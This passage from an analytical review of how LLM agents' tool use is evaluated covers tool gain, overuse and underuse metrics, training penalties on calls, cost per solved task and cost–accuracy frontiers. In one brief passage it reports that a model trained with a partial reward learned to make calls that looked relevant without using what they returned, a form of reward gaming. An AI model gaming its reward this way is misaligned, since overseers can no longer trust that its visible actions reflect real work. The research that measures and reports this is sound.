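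The overlap is higher with two alternatives because a success counts if either one matches it. The team's results for the separate benchmarks imply that the same agent with code forbidden matched about 85% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 91% of Thyme's. Thyme's figure is weak evidence about tools because it called one in only 804 runs, compared with about 28,000 for DeepEyesV2 on the same benchmarks. The overlap also varied widely between benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, 25.7% of DeepEyesV2's successes were ones that neither alternative matched, compared with only 0.7% on the text-reading set OCRBench.

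Overlap counts only the answers that tools might have won. Guo and colleagues also counted losses, using the questions on which the agent called a tool and comparing it with the same agent without code:

| Result | DeepEyesV2 (%) | Thyme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

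For DeepEyesV2, the wins and losses are almost equal. Some of each are probably due to chance, since two runs of the same agent can differ.

To find out which part of a call affected the answer, the team edited finished runs and had the agent answer again. One version kept the code but replaced its result with an empty placeholder, and the other kept the result but removed the code. On questions about photographs, DeepEyesV2 with only the code agreed with the full agent 90.0% of the time, meaning both were right or both were wrong. With only the results, agreement was 82.8%, no better than with code forbidden (82.9%). So for DeepEyesV2 on these questions, writing the code seems to have mattered more than what the code returned. However, the test is slightly biased against the results, because a result without the call that produced it is an unfamiliar input. Thyme agreed with its full version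 slightly more often when it kept the results (99.4%) than when it kept the code (99.2%).

I would not extend these findings to search engines, because a search can return a fact that the model never learned, while cropping a photograph only makes details already in it easier to see. The large gains on SimpleQA fit this difference.

### How the wording changes the comparison

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked whether tools make comparisons between models more stable. They tested six open models in five subjects, with five wordings of each instruction. Several of their conditions help to show where a gain comes from. These are the accuracies of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, averaged over the wordings:

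| Subject | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | Working tools | Tools that return "no information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Graphs | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Music | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Financial tables | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Tools helped most when a program could answer the question directly, such as by counting the atoms in a molecule. In mathematics, the tools were a calculator and an equation solver, and the model had to work out what to do with their results. Phi-4's tool gain there was +0.43 compared with answering immediately, but −0.08 compared with reasoning first. For most of the other models, too, tools seemed to help in mathematics against the first baseline and harm against the second, so anyone reporting tool gain should specify whether the model could reason before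 answering without tools. Phi-4 scored 0.76 even when the mathematics tools returned nothing useful, so their results seem to have added little.

To measure stability, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the accuracy difference between two models under each wording and subtracted the smallest difference from the largest. If one model leads by 12 points under one wording and trails by 5 under another, the spread is 17 points. The median spread for molecules with tools was also 17 points. When they put the tool's report in the prompt, so that no model had to call the tool, the median fell to 2 points.

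Accuracy varied with the wording mostly because the models called tools more often under some wordings than others. On molecule tasks, a model that called a tool was right in at least 97% of cases, but some wordings led some models to call tools less often. For one molecule, Qwen3-8B called the atom counter under four of the five wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, it counted the atoms in text, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong.

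A change of wording can change how models rank. A pair of models counted as reversed when one led by more than 0.05 under one wording and trailed by more than 0.05 under another. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs reversed in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. Without tools, no pair reversed in any subject. Choosing a model from a single wording lost only about 0.03 of accuracy in music and less than 0.01 in the other subjects, because the models that changed places were often close.

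Most of these runs used plain-text tool calls. When three of the models used their built-in call format instead, they called a tool in every molecule run and the extra spread disappeared. The built-in format did not reliably fix the problem on mathematics and tables.

TIDE-Bench also uses plain-text calls, so GPT-5.4's 36 calls may reflect that format more than how often the model would search in an ordinary product. Li and colleagues did not test this by running GPT-5.4 with its built-in call format.

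## Whether a particular tool call was necessary

Tool gain is an average over many questions, so it does not show whether any single call was worth making. To judge one call, an evaluator has to decide what "necessary" means, and researchers use at least four definitions:

- Nobody could do the task without the tool.
- This model could not have answered without the tool, although another model might have.
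- The answer does not follow from the evidence in the run without this result.
- The run would have been less likely to succeed without this call.

The Harwick Bridge runs show how much these definitions differ. Suppose that the same model gives the correct year in three of eight attempts without a search tool, and that every search in Run C returned the year.

| Definition | Run A: one search | Run B: no search | Run C: seven searches |
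|---|---|---|---|
| Task impossible without the tool | Unnecessary | No search missing | All unnecessary |
| Model could not answer alone | Necessary | A search was missing | One necessary, but no way to say which |
| Answer does not follow without the result | Necessary | Answer has no support | First necessary, other six not |
| Removing the call lowers the chance of success | Necessary | A search would have helped | None necessary on its own |

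The second row depends on how often a model must succeed to count as able to answer. A model that is right in three of eight attempts qualifies if one success is enough, but not if it has to succeed at least half the time. The last row gives an odd result for Run C. None of its seven searches counts as necessary, because the other six would still supply the year if any one were missing, even though the run needed a search.

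### What the model can do alone

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measure tool overuse, which means calling tools where the model could have answered correctly without them. They ask each question with and without tools. If α is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those on which it calls at least one tool when it can, then

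tool overuse rate = α · β

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly alone and calls a tool on 45 of those 60. Then α is 0.60, β is 0.75 and the overuse rate is 0.45. A stronger model that answers 90 alone and calls a tool on 45 of them has the same overuse rate but is more selective (β is 0.50), so β is worth publishing as well. Runs A and C also count the same toward the rate, because a run with seven calls counts once.

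On GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, Llama-3.1-8B had an overuse rate above 50%. Qian and colleagues also gave two agent systems 50 GSM8K questions that needed no tools, and told the systems to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls, 35 to its file system, often to save results it no longer needed. AgentGPT made 16 calls to a code tool, some after it had already produced the answer. Both took about ten times as long as the GPT model alone.

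*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the difficulty of each task in advance. Its benchmark, When2Tool, covers three reasons for needing a tool: the calculation is too large, the model lacks the fact, or the procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Each type of task has easy, medium and hard versions. An easy knowledge task is to name the capital of France, while a hard one is to answer a question about an invented entity that cannot appear in any training data. The hard knowledge tasks therefore come close to meeting the strictest definition of necessity, under which no model could succeed without the tool.

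The measure is the number of calls at each level. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, about two per task. These counts overstate the waste, because a task is called easy if most models, but not necessarily all, can do it unaided. When Sun and colleagues told the models not to use tools, accuracy on the easy tasks fell by an average of 18.1 percentage points across six models, so some of the calls were useful. Soni's unnecessary-use rate has the same weakness, because it assumes that every model can answer the control tasks unaided.

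### Comparing systems on the same question

Much of the work on efficient tool use deals only with unnecessary calls. Chen, Dong and Dou (2025), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, argue that it neglects tool underuse, in which a model fails to make a call it needs. They propose a Necessity score that compares several systems on the same questions. For each question, N_in is the number of systems that made more calls than the system under test and got the answer wrong. N_co is the number that made fewer calls and got it right.

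Necessity = scaled average of (N_in − N_co) over all questions

The scaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. Here is an invented comparison of three systems on two questions:

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average of N_in − N_co | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 call, right | 2 calls, right | 0 | 0.75 |
| Y | 3 calls, wrong | 4 calls, right | −1.5 | 0 |
| Z | No calls, right | No calls, wrong | 0.5 | 1 |

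On Question 1, X gains a point because Y made more tool calls and failed, and loses a point because Z made fewer and succeeded. X neither gains nor loses a point on Question 2, so its average score is 0.

Z gets the best score even though it failed the one question that needed a tool. Chen and colleagues intend the score to expose underuse, but the formula ignores whether the system's own answer is right. A system that never calls a tool cannot lose points, since no other system can make fewer calls. A system's score also depends on which other systems are in the comparison. If Y is removed, X's score falls from 0.75 to 0 without any change in X's behaviour.

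Tool-Light, the system that Chen and colleagues trained, scored 0.75 on Necessity. A variant trained on randomly chosen good examples scored 0.63, and its average performance over ten test sets was 53.6, compared with 58.0 for Tool-Light. Here the system with the higher Necessity score was also more accurate, but a system that makes few tool calls could score well on Necessity without being accurate.

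### Judging each call in order

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, avoid the odd result for Run C by taking the calls in order. The marginal tool utility of call i is the change in the chance of success when the call is added to those before it:

Δ_i = P(success after calls 1 to i) − P(success after calls 1 to i − 1)

In Run C, the first search raises the chance of success a lot, and the other six raise it little or not at all. Iskandar and Gamez define tool efficiency as the share of calls with a positive Δ, which would be about 1/7 here, close to TRACE's efficiency ratio for the same run. Calculating Δ exactly would require many reruns from every point in the trajectory, so they use an LLM judge to decide only whether Δ is positive.

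They tested this on 25 tasks in which an agent has to find and fix a software fault. Besides its ordinary coding tools, the agent could read system logs, the developers' chat and their project tickets. The team then removed some of these sources.

| Sources available | Solved by GPT-5.3-Codex | Solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool efficiency, GPT | Tool efficiency, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
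| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 | – | – |

These results agree with the judge's ratings, which were useful for most log calls and useless for most chat and ticket calls. The support is modest, since removing the logs reduced the number of tasks solved by only three or four. The test also checks the ratings only for each tool as a whole, although the measure is meant to rate individual calls.

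Efficiency rose because the agents could no longer call the other two sources, not because they used the logs better. The judge rated 52 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 79 log calls useful (66%) when the agent had all three sources, and 58 of 87 (67%) when it had only logs. For Gemini, the share went from 55% to 53%.

Adding up signs also gives every useful call the same weight. GPT-5.3-Codex made 23 useful ticket calls and 53 useless ones, so the tool's total is negative. The total would be the same even if one of the 23 useful calls had made it possible to solve a difficult task.

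### How common overuse is

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested 16 models on mathematics with a Python tool. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. The question counted as simple for that model if at least half of the answers were right, and as complex otherwise. The model then answered again with the tool available and decided for itself whether to call it. These are the GSM8K results for six of the models:

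| Model | Calls per simple question | Calls per complex question | Accuracy on simple questions without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3 | 94.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 1.83 | 89.9 | 96.9 |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | 98.1 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 88.6 | 39.4 |

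Zeng and colleagues report an average of 0.93 tool calls per simple question, which is roughly the mean of their averages for three groups of models. The average over all 16 models is 0.87. The four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42, compared with 0.53 for leading commercial models. The spread within groups is wide, though, and those four models ranged from 0.21 to 3.09. Most models called the tool almost as often on simple questions as on complex ones.

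Accuracy on simple questions fell for 14 of the 16 models. Part of the drop may come from how the questions were selected. A question near the threshold can count as simple because the model was lucky in the eight attempts, so a fresh set of attempts without tools would probably score a little lower too. This could explain some of the smaller drops, but not Llama-3.2-3B's loss of 49 points.

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for overuse, one of which is that models misjudge what they can do. To test this, they had the model answer each question 1,024 times without tools, then compared the share of correct answers with the number of calls it made when it had tools. A model that judged itself well would make fewer calls as that share rose. Qwen3-8B instead averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools. It averaged only 0.56 calls in the table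 of simple GSM8K questions, so the count seems to depend heavily on the set-up. The flat relationship between correct answers and calls is better evidence for the explanation than any single call count.

The other explanation is that many developers train tool use with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, so an extra call doesn't lower the reward. During this kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. Averaged over three test sets, calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

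Reinforcement learning can also reduce tool calls. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learning to use image tools went from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. Nor are additional calls always wasteful. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that training raised a model's calls per run from under one to about one, while its accuracy on a number puzzle improved.

### Necessity as a training target

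Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, assume that for each model and question there is a smallest number of calls that leads to a correct answer. Nobody knows this number in advance, so their method, OTC, uses the fewest calls found so far in any correct attempt at the question. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer with m calls, where the fewest so far is n, earns

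sin(π · m / (m + n)) if n is above 0, and cos(π · m / (2m + c)) if n is 0

The constant c sets how quickly the reward falls. It was 4 in the paper's search experiments, which allowed at most four searches, so Run C, which exceeds that limit, only illustrates the formula. If the model has produced only Runs A and C, n is 1, and the reward is sin(π/2) = 1 for Run A and sin(7π/8) ≈ 0.38 for Run C. Once the model produces Run B, n becomes 0. The reward is then 1 for Run B, cos(π/6) ≈ 0.87 for Run A and about 0.34 for Run C. A single correct answer from memory therefore makes the reward lower for the run with a source than for the run without one, even if the model is usually wrong from memory.

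Wang and colleagues compared OTC with two earlier methods that reward only correct answers, Search-R1 for search and ToRL for code. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model and test | Calls per question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, factual questions (PPO) | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9 → 44.6 |
| 3B, factual questions (PPO) | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3 → 35.5 |
| 3B, factual questions (GRPO) | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4 → 44.4 |
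| 7B, AIME 2024 mathematics (GRPO) | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7 → 36.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 mathematics (GRPO) | 2.1 → 0.8 | 26.7 → 23.3 |

The number of tool calls fell in every comparison, while accuracy rose, fell or stayed level. The drop on AIME 2025 amounts to one problem out of 30. The abstract's phrase "comparable answer accuracy" describes the larger models more accurately than the 3B model, whose accuracy on factual questions fell almost five points with one algorithm and rose four with the other.

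Later work has criticised the penalty. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that OTC's reference number drifts as the model changes, and *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) argues that a penalty strong enough to stop unnecessary calls on easy questions will also discourage useful calls on hard ones. It adds that this kind of training compares each attempt with the others on the same question, so when all the attempts are correct, those with more calls than average still receive a negative signal.

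Their own method penalises tool calls only when the model answers an easier question correctly, and caps the penalty so that it should not outweigh correctness. On GSM8K, calls by a 7B model fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per question while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. Accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by 2.4 points.

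Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward a model for gathering necessary evidence instead of for making few tool calls. The model answers questions about images and can crop the image, search for similar images or search for text. Before the main training, a stronger model lists the steps needed to answer each question, giving each step a goal, a tool and the information to extract. The model being trained earns credit for the first call that pursues a listed goal and for extracting the information. It loses credit for calls that match no goal and for repeated calls with the same goal.

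The resulting model made fewer calls than SenseNova-MARS-8B, the strongest rival, and was more accurate. On search tasks it made 1.89 calls per question against 2.54 and scored 60.6% against 58.1%. On visual tasks it made 1.08 calls against 1.86 and scored 83.4% against 81.9%. Rewarding only correct answers gave almost the same overall accuracy as the full reward (69.63% and 69.69%) but about twice as many calls (3.11 and 1.55). That version was trained on fewer questions, so the comparison is not exact.

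Long and colleagues got much worse results with a partial reward that gave credit for pursuing the right goals but not for extracting the information, and that dropped the penalty for repeats. The model averaged 5.36 calls, and its accuracy on search tasks fell to 34.6%. It had learned to make calls that looked relevant without using what they returned.

### When checking is worth its price

Most of these measures and rewards treat a call that confirms a correct belief as waste. The overuse rate counts it against the model, OTC gives a lower reward for it, and Long and colleagues penalise it as a repeat or a call without a goal. But the model has to decide whether to make the call without the evaluator's answer key, when its belief may be wrong, so checking can be reasonable even if the belief turns out to be correct.

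Zeng and colleagues give a rule that can settle when a check pays. A call is worth making if

ΔP > (λ / R) · ΔC

where ΔP is the increase in the chance of a correct answer, ΔC is the extra cost, R is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. Under a reward that ignores cost, λ is 0 and any improvement, however small, justifies another call.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a check repairs 80% of its wrong answers but spoils 1% of its right ones. Then

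ΔP = 0.05 × 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

A one-cent check is worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than about 33 cents. That would be true for a question about a medicine dose or a tax payment, but probably not for a pub quiz question. If the model is right 99.5% of the time, the same check lowers the chance of success by about 0.006, so it does harm even if it is free. This may partly explain why accuracy fell on simple questions in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

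By the same calculation, a second search for the same fact is often a poor check, because it may return the same mistaken page and correct nothing. In Run C, a search that found an independent source, such as a newspaper report of the opening, would be more useful than five searches that returned copies of the first page.

The rule doesn't account for the value to users of having a source they can check. An evaluator can include this by valuing a sourced answer more than an unsourced one, which justifies some calls that the overuse rate counts as unnecessary.

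### What underuse costs

A needless call wastes some money and time, and sometimes lowers accuracy. Skipping a call on a question the model cannot answer alone usually leads to a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues told six models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly. On easy tasks, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per task and lost 6.3 points of accuracy. On hard tasks, they made 0.35 fewer calls and lost 11.1 points, almost three times as much accuracy per call avoided. Banning tools entirely lowered accuracy on the hard tasks by 41.4 points.

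The size of the loss depends on the model. When told to use tools sparingly, Llama-3.3-70B made 0.34 fewer calls per hard task and lost almost no accuracy, and it became slightly more accurate on the easy and medium tasks. The instruction would be an easy improvement for that model, but Qwen3-4B lost accuracy at every difficulty level.

Models also underuse tools even when they aren't told to limit calls. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they answered correctly less than 20% of the time without tools. The same model can therefore waste calls on questions it can answer without them and skip calls on questions it can't, and the average number of calls per question would hide both faults.

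Sun and colleagues looked for a way to cut only the needless calls. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to answer and trained a simple classifier on it to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They then started each reply with a sentence, chosen by the classifier's prediction, saying either that the model needed a tool or that it could answer directly. This reduced calls by 0.48 per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly reduced calls by about as much (0.46) but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

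The paper's title, which says that models "already know" when to call tools, goes further than this result. The classifier learned from 900 labelled tasks of the same kinds as the test tasks, and it may partly detect features visible in the question, such as very large numbers. It still performed well among tasks of the same difficulty, so it probably detects more than the difficulty level. Developers need access to the model's internal activity to use the method, which companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide.

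## What a run costs and how cost is set beside accuracy

Developers who cut tool calls are usually trying to save money or time, but the number of calls is only a rough guide to either.

### Calls, tokens, time and money

An evaluator can count tool calls directly from the trajectory. Counting tokens takes more care because the model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold has to send it the whole record again each time. If a run has ten steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the record ends at 10,000 tokens, but the model has processed 55,000 in total.

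For running time, *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gives

T ≈ N_out / r + t_pre + t_tool

where N_out is the number of tokens the model writes, r is the number it writes per second, t_pre is the time it needs to process its input and t_tool is the time spent waiting for tools. A slow simulator can therefore dominate a run with few tokens.

Money depends on the type of token. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the price of one step as

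C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O

R is input that the provider cached at an earlier step, W is new input that it caches for later steps, U is new input that it does not cache, and O is output. Each p is the matching price per token. The prices for Claude Opus 5.5 were $0.22 per million tokens for cached input, $5.50 for input written to the cache, $4.40 for other new input and $22 for output.

Suppose the record already holds 100,000 tokens, and the model writes a 500-token request and gets back a 1,000-token result. Re-reading the record costs 2.2 cents, the request 1.1 cents and the result about half a cent, so re-reading accounts for more than half of the call's price. Among runs with records of similar length, Park and colleagues found that those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as those with fewer.

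Ignoring the caching discount would put the price of the same step at about 46 cents, twelve times too high. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the actual bill, the cost without the discount, and a count that gives every model the same price per token. Published savings are hard to compare unless evaluators say which measure they used.

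TIDE-Bench shows how far the measures can diverge. These are averages over its systems when they had tools:

| Question set | Calls per question | Tokens | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 1,079 | 26 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.64 | 6,162 | 252 |
| SimpleQA | 0.96 | 1,199 | 100 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.44 | 1,199 | 37 |

Omni-MATH took almost the same number of calls as GSM8K, but nearly six times as many tokens and ten times as much time. SimpleQA and SQuAD v2 used the same number of tokens, though SimpleQA took twice as many calls. Across models, too, more calls did not always mean more tokens. Search-R1 averaged 2.1 calls and 1,529 tokens per question, while Qwen3-4B averaged 0.4 calls and 3,957 tokens, mostly because it reasons at length.

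Li and colleagues report that on MATH and Omni-MATH the systems sometimes used fewer tokens with tools than without, and suggest that a short program can replace a long calculation in text. That is plausible, but the saving on MATH was probably small, since runs with tools averaged 1,894 tokens and runs without tools could write at most 2,048. The same limit makes a saving on Omni-MATH hard to explain, because runs with tools averaged about three times that many tokens. Either the limit or the token count must have differed from the published description. Accuracy was also slightly lower with tools on both sets.

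### Quality per call

TIDE-Bench's tool efficiency (quality divided by calls, averaged over runs with at least one call) puts cost and quality into one number. The Harwick Bridge runs were all correct, so Run A (one search) scores 1, Run C (seven) scores 1/7 and Run D (two failed searches and a lucky guess) scores 1/2:

(1 + 1/7 + 1/2) / 3 ≈ 0.55

The average leaves out Run B, even though it was the cheapest run. Run D ranks above Run C, even though the system found the answer in Run C and invented its evidence in Run D. A system can score at most 0.25 on a hard question that needs four calls, however well it handles the question.

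The average can also rise when a system gives up on hard questions. Suppose a system answers 50 easy questions correctly with one call each and 50 hard ones correctly with four calls each. Its tool efficiency is 0.625. If it instead guesses wrongly on the hard questions without making a call, those questions drop out of the average and its efficiency rises to 1, while its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

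The published results have some of these oddities:

| System | Tool efficiency | Average tool gain | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.532 | 0.000 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o | 0.430 | +0.044 | 1.029 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.404 | +0.067 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.369 | −0.037 | 0.012 |
| Search-R1 | 0.186 | +0.066 | 2.112 |

Qwen3-8B has the best efficiency of the eight systems, even though it gained nothing from its tools on average. Search-R1 has the worst efficiency but almost the largest gain. GPT-5.4's efficiency score is based on at most about 36 of its 3,000 runs, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.16. That range includes the scores of every system in the table except Search-R1.

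A simple improvement is to divide total quality by total calls. The four Harwick runs have four correct answers and ten calls, or 0.4 correct answers per call. This ratio includes Run B and counts all of Run C's wasted calls, but it still treats every call as equally expensive. It also gives Run D full credit, which only a check on grounding would prevent.

### Counting only the successful runs

Some evaluators measure efficiency only on successful runs, as TRACE does when it measures the share of evidence that is useful. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares ways of connecting models to tools on a software task, argues for treating monetary cost the same way. It reasons that a failed run delivers nothing, so averaging its cost with a successful run's gives a figure that describes neither run.

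Comparing average cost over successful runs alone can be misleading, because systems succeed on different tasks. Suppose two systems each attempt six easy tasks and four hard ones. The first solves the easy tasks for $0.10 each, then spends $2 on each hard task and fails. The second also solves the easy tasks for $0.10 each, and it solves the hard ones for $1 each. The first system averages $0.10 per successful run and the second $0.46, even though the first spent $8.60 in total to solve six tasks and the second spent $4.60 to solve all ten.

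Failed runs often use more tokens, time or money than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs took about four times as long as successful ones and cost 27% more. Part of this difference is probably due to task difficulty, since agents fail more often on hard tasks, which would take longer anyway.

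The paper on scaffolding reports the completion rate beside the cost of completed runs, and analyzes the cost of failures separately. This is reasonable as long as readers look at all three, because a reader who sees only the cost of completed runs will underestimate what an unreliable system costs to use.

### Cost per solved task

Cost per solved task is a single figure that includes the cost of failures. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines it for one model and one problem as the average cost of an attempt divided by the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. *Efficient Agents* (2025) applies the measure to tool-using systems.

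*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* prices failures separately, which makes it easier to see where the money goes. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a user who retries until one works will have (1 − p)/p failures on average along the way. The expected cost is therefore

cost per solved task = c_pass + c_fail · (1 − p)/p

where c_pass and c_fail are the costs of a successful and a failed run. This equals the *Cost-of-Pass* figure, because the average attempt costs p·c_pass + (1 − p)·c_fail, and dividing that by p gives the same result.

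Suppose a successful run costs $0.40 and a failed one $1.00. Including failed runs, the average cost per solved task is $0.65 at a success rate of 80%, $1.40 at 50% and $19.40 at 5%. A second system that costs half as much per run but succeeds only a quarter of the time costs $1.70 per solved task, more than the first system at 50%. The price per token can mislead. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, GPT-5-nano had the cheapest tokens of the models tested, but it averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, compared with 56 calls and 47 minutes for DeepSeek-V3.2.

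The formula assumes that the user can tell when a run has failed. If a person has to check every attempt, and each check takes $2 of their time, checking adds $2/p to the cost of a solved task. With a 50% success rate, that cost rises from $1.40 to $5.40, and most of it is the person's time. For work that is hard to check, a small improvement in reliability is therefore worth more than a large cut in token prices.

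Cost per solved task also assumes that retrying helps. Evaluators usually calculate it by dividing the total bill for a benchmark by the number of tasks solved. If a system always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, the result is finite, even though no amount of retrying will solve those 40.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 attempts at each, and calculated both the cost per successful attempt and the total cost divided by the number of tasks a model solved in all 20 attempts. The second figure is therefore much larger and is not the price of doing a task once.

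| Model | Cost per successful attempt (rank) | Total cost per task solved 20 times out of 20 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.127 (1st) | third |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.131 (2nd) | $6.80 (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | eighth | $7.45 (2nd) |

On these figures, a company that can easily check and repeat the work would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, while one that needs the same task done correctly every day has good reason to consider GPT-5.4 or GPT-6 Astra.

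### The cost–accuracy frontier

Cost per solved task still hides how many tasks a system can solve. Here are five invented systems, each tested once on 100 tasks:

| System | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | $4 | $0.10 |
| Q | 60 | $30 | $0.50 |
| R | 55 | $40 | $0.73 |
| S | 80 | $40 | $0.50 |
| T | 82 | $400 | $4.88 |

P costs the least per solved task but fails 60 of the 100 tasks. The cost–accuracy frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy. R is not on it, because Q solves more tasks for less money. The other four systems are on it, and the choice between them depends on how much a solved task is worth. T solves two more tasks than S and costs $360 more, so moving from S to T makes sense only if each extra solved task is worth at least $180.

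A stricter version of the frontier allows mixing. For example, a company could send a random 28% of its tasks to P and the rest to S. That would cost about $30 per 100 tasks, the same as Q, and solve about 69 of them, compared with Q's 60. Q therefore drops out too, leaving only P, S and T.

A frontier lets readers see the options and choose for themselves, which is its main advantage over a single ratio. But it depends heavily on accurate cost figures. If an accounting error doubled S's cost to $80 and left the others unchanged, a mixture of P and S would no longer beat Q, and Q would return to the frontier.

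### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, is the largest published attempt to compare many agents on both cost and accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. HAL uses the stricter cost-accuracy frontier, which allows for mixing agents.

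Higher spending seldom produced the best result. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's cost-accuracy frontier, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on seven frontiers, while GPT-5 and o4-mini with low reasoning effort were each on four.

The scaffold also had a large effect. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and was two percentage points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website shows a proportionally wider cost gap on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where two systems tied at 9.2% but one cost $1.74 and the other $111.11.

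Frontiers drawn in dollars go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier on one of eight benchmarks but on the token frontier on three, so a price cut could have changed its position without any change in the model. OpenAI's o3 has fallen in price by 80% since its release. The models in the study are also well behind today's, and Princeton has paused adding new ones. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the paper's best system scored 51% for $412. Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold later scored 78% for $87, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

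With newer models, the scaffold may matter more for cost than for accuracy. Park and colleagues ran recent GPT and Claude models and a Qwen model on 100 programming and command-line tasks. A scaffold that offered little more than a command line matched Claude Code and Codex on accuracy, while those two easily cost twice as much. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which compares general-purpose agents built on slightly older models, finds that changing only the scaffold affects both score and cost.

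### More reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs is stronger than this result supports, because the 21 include ties.

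Even the more careful statement rests on weak evidence. The team could afford only one run for most systems, and on a benchmark of 50 tasks, chance alone can move a score by several points. The "high" setting for Claude models allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is little for a long task, and OpenAI does not publish what its settings mean. The result is a good reason to test a higher setting before paying for it, but it does not show that extra reasoning does harm.

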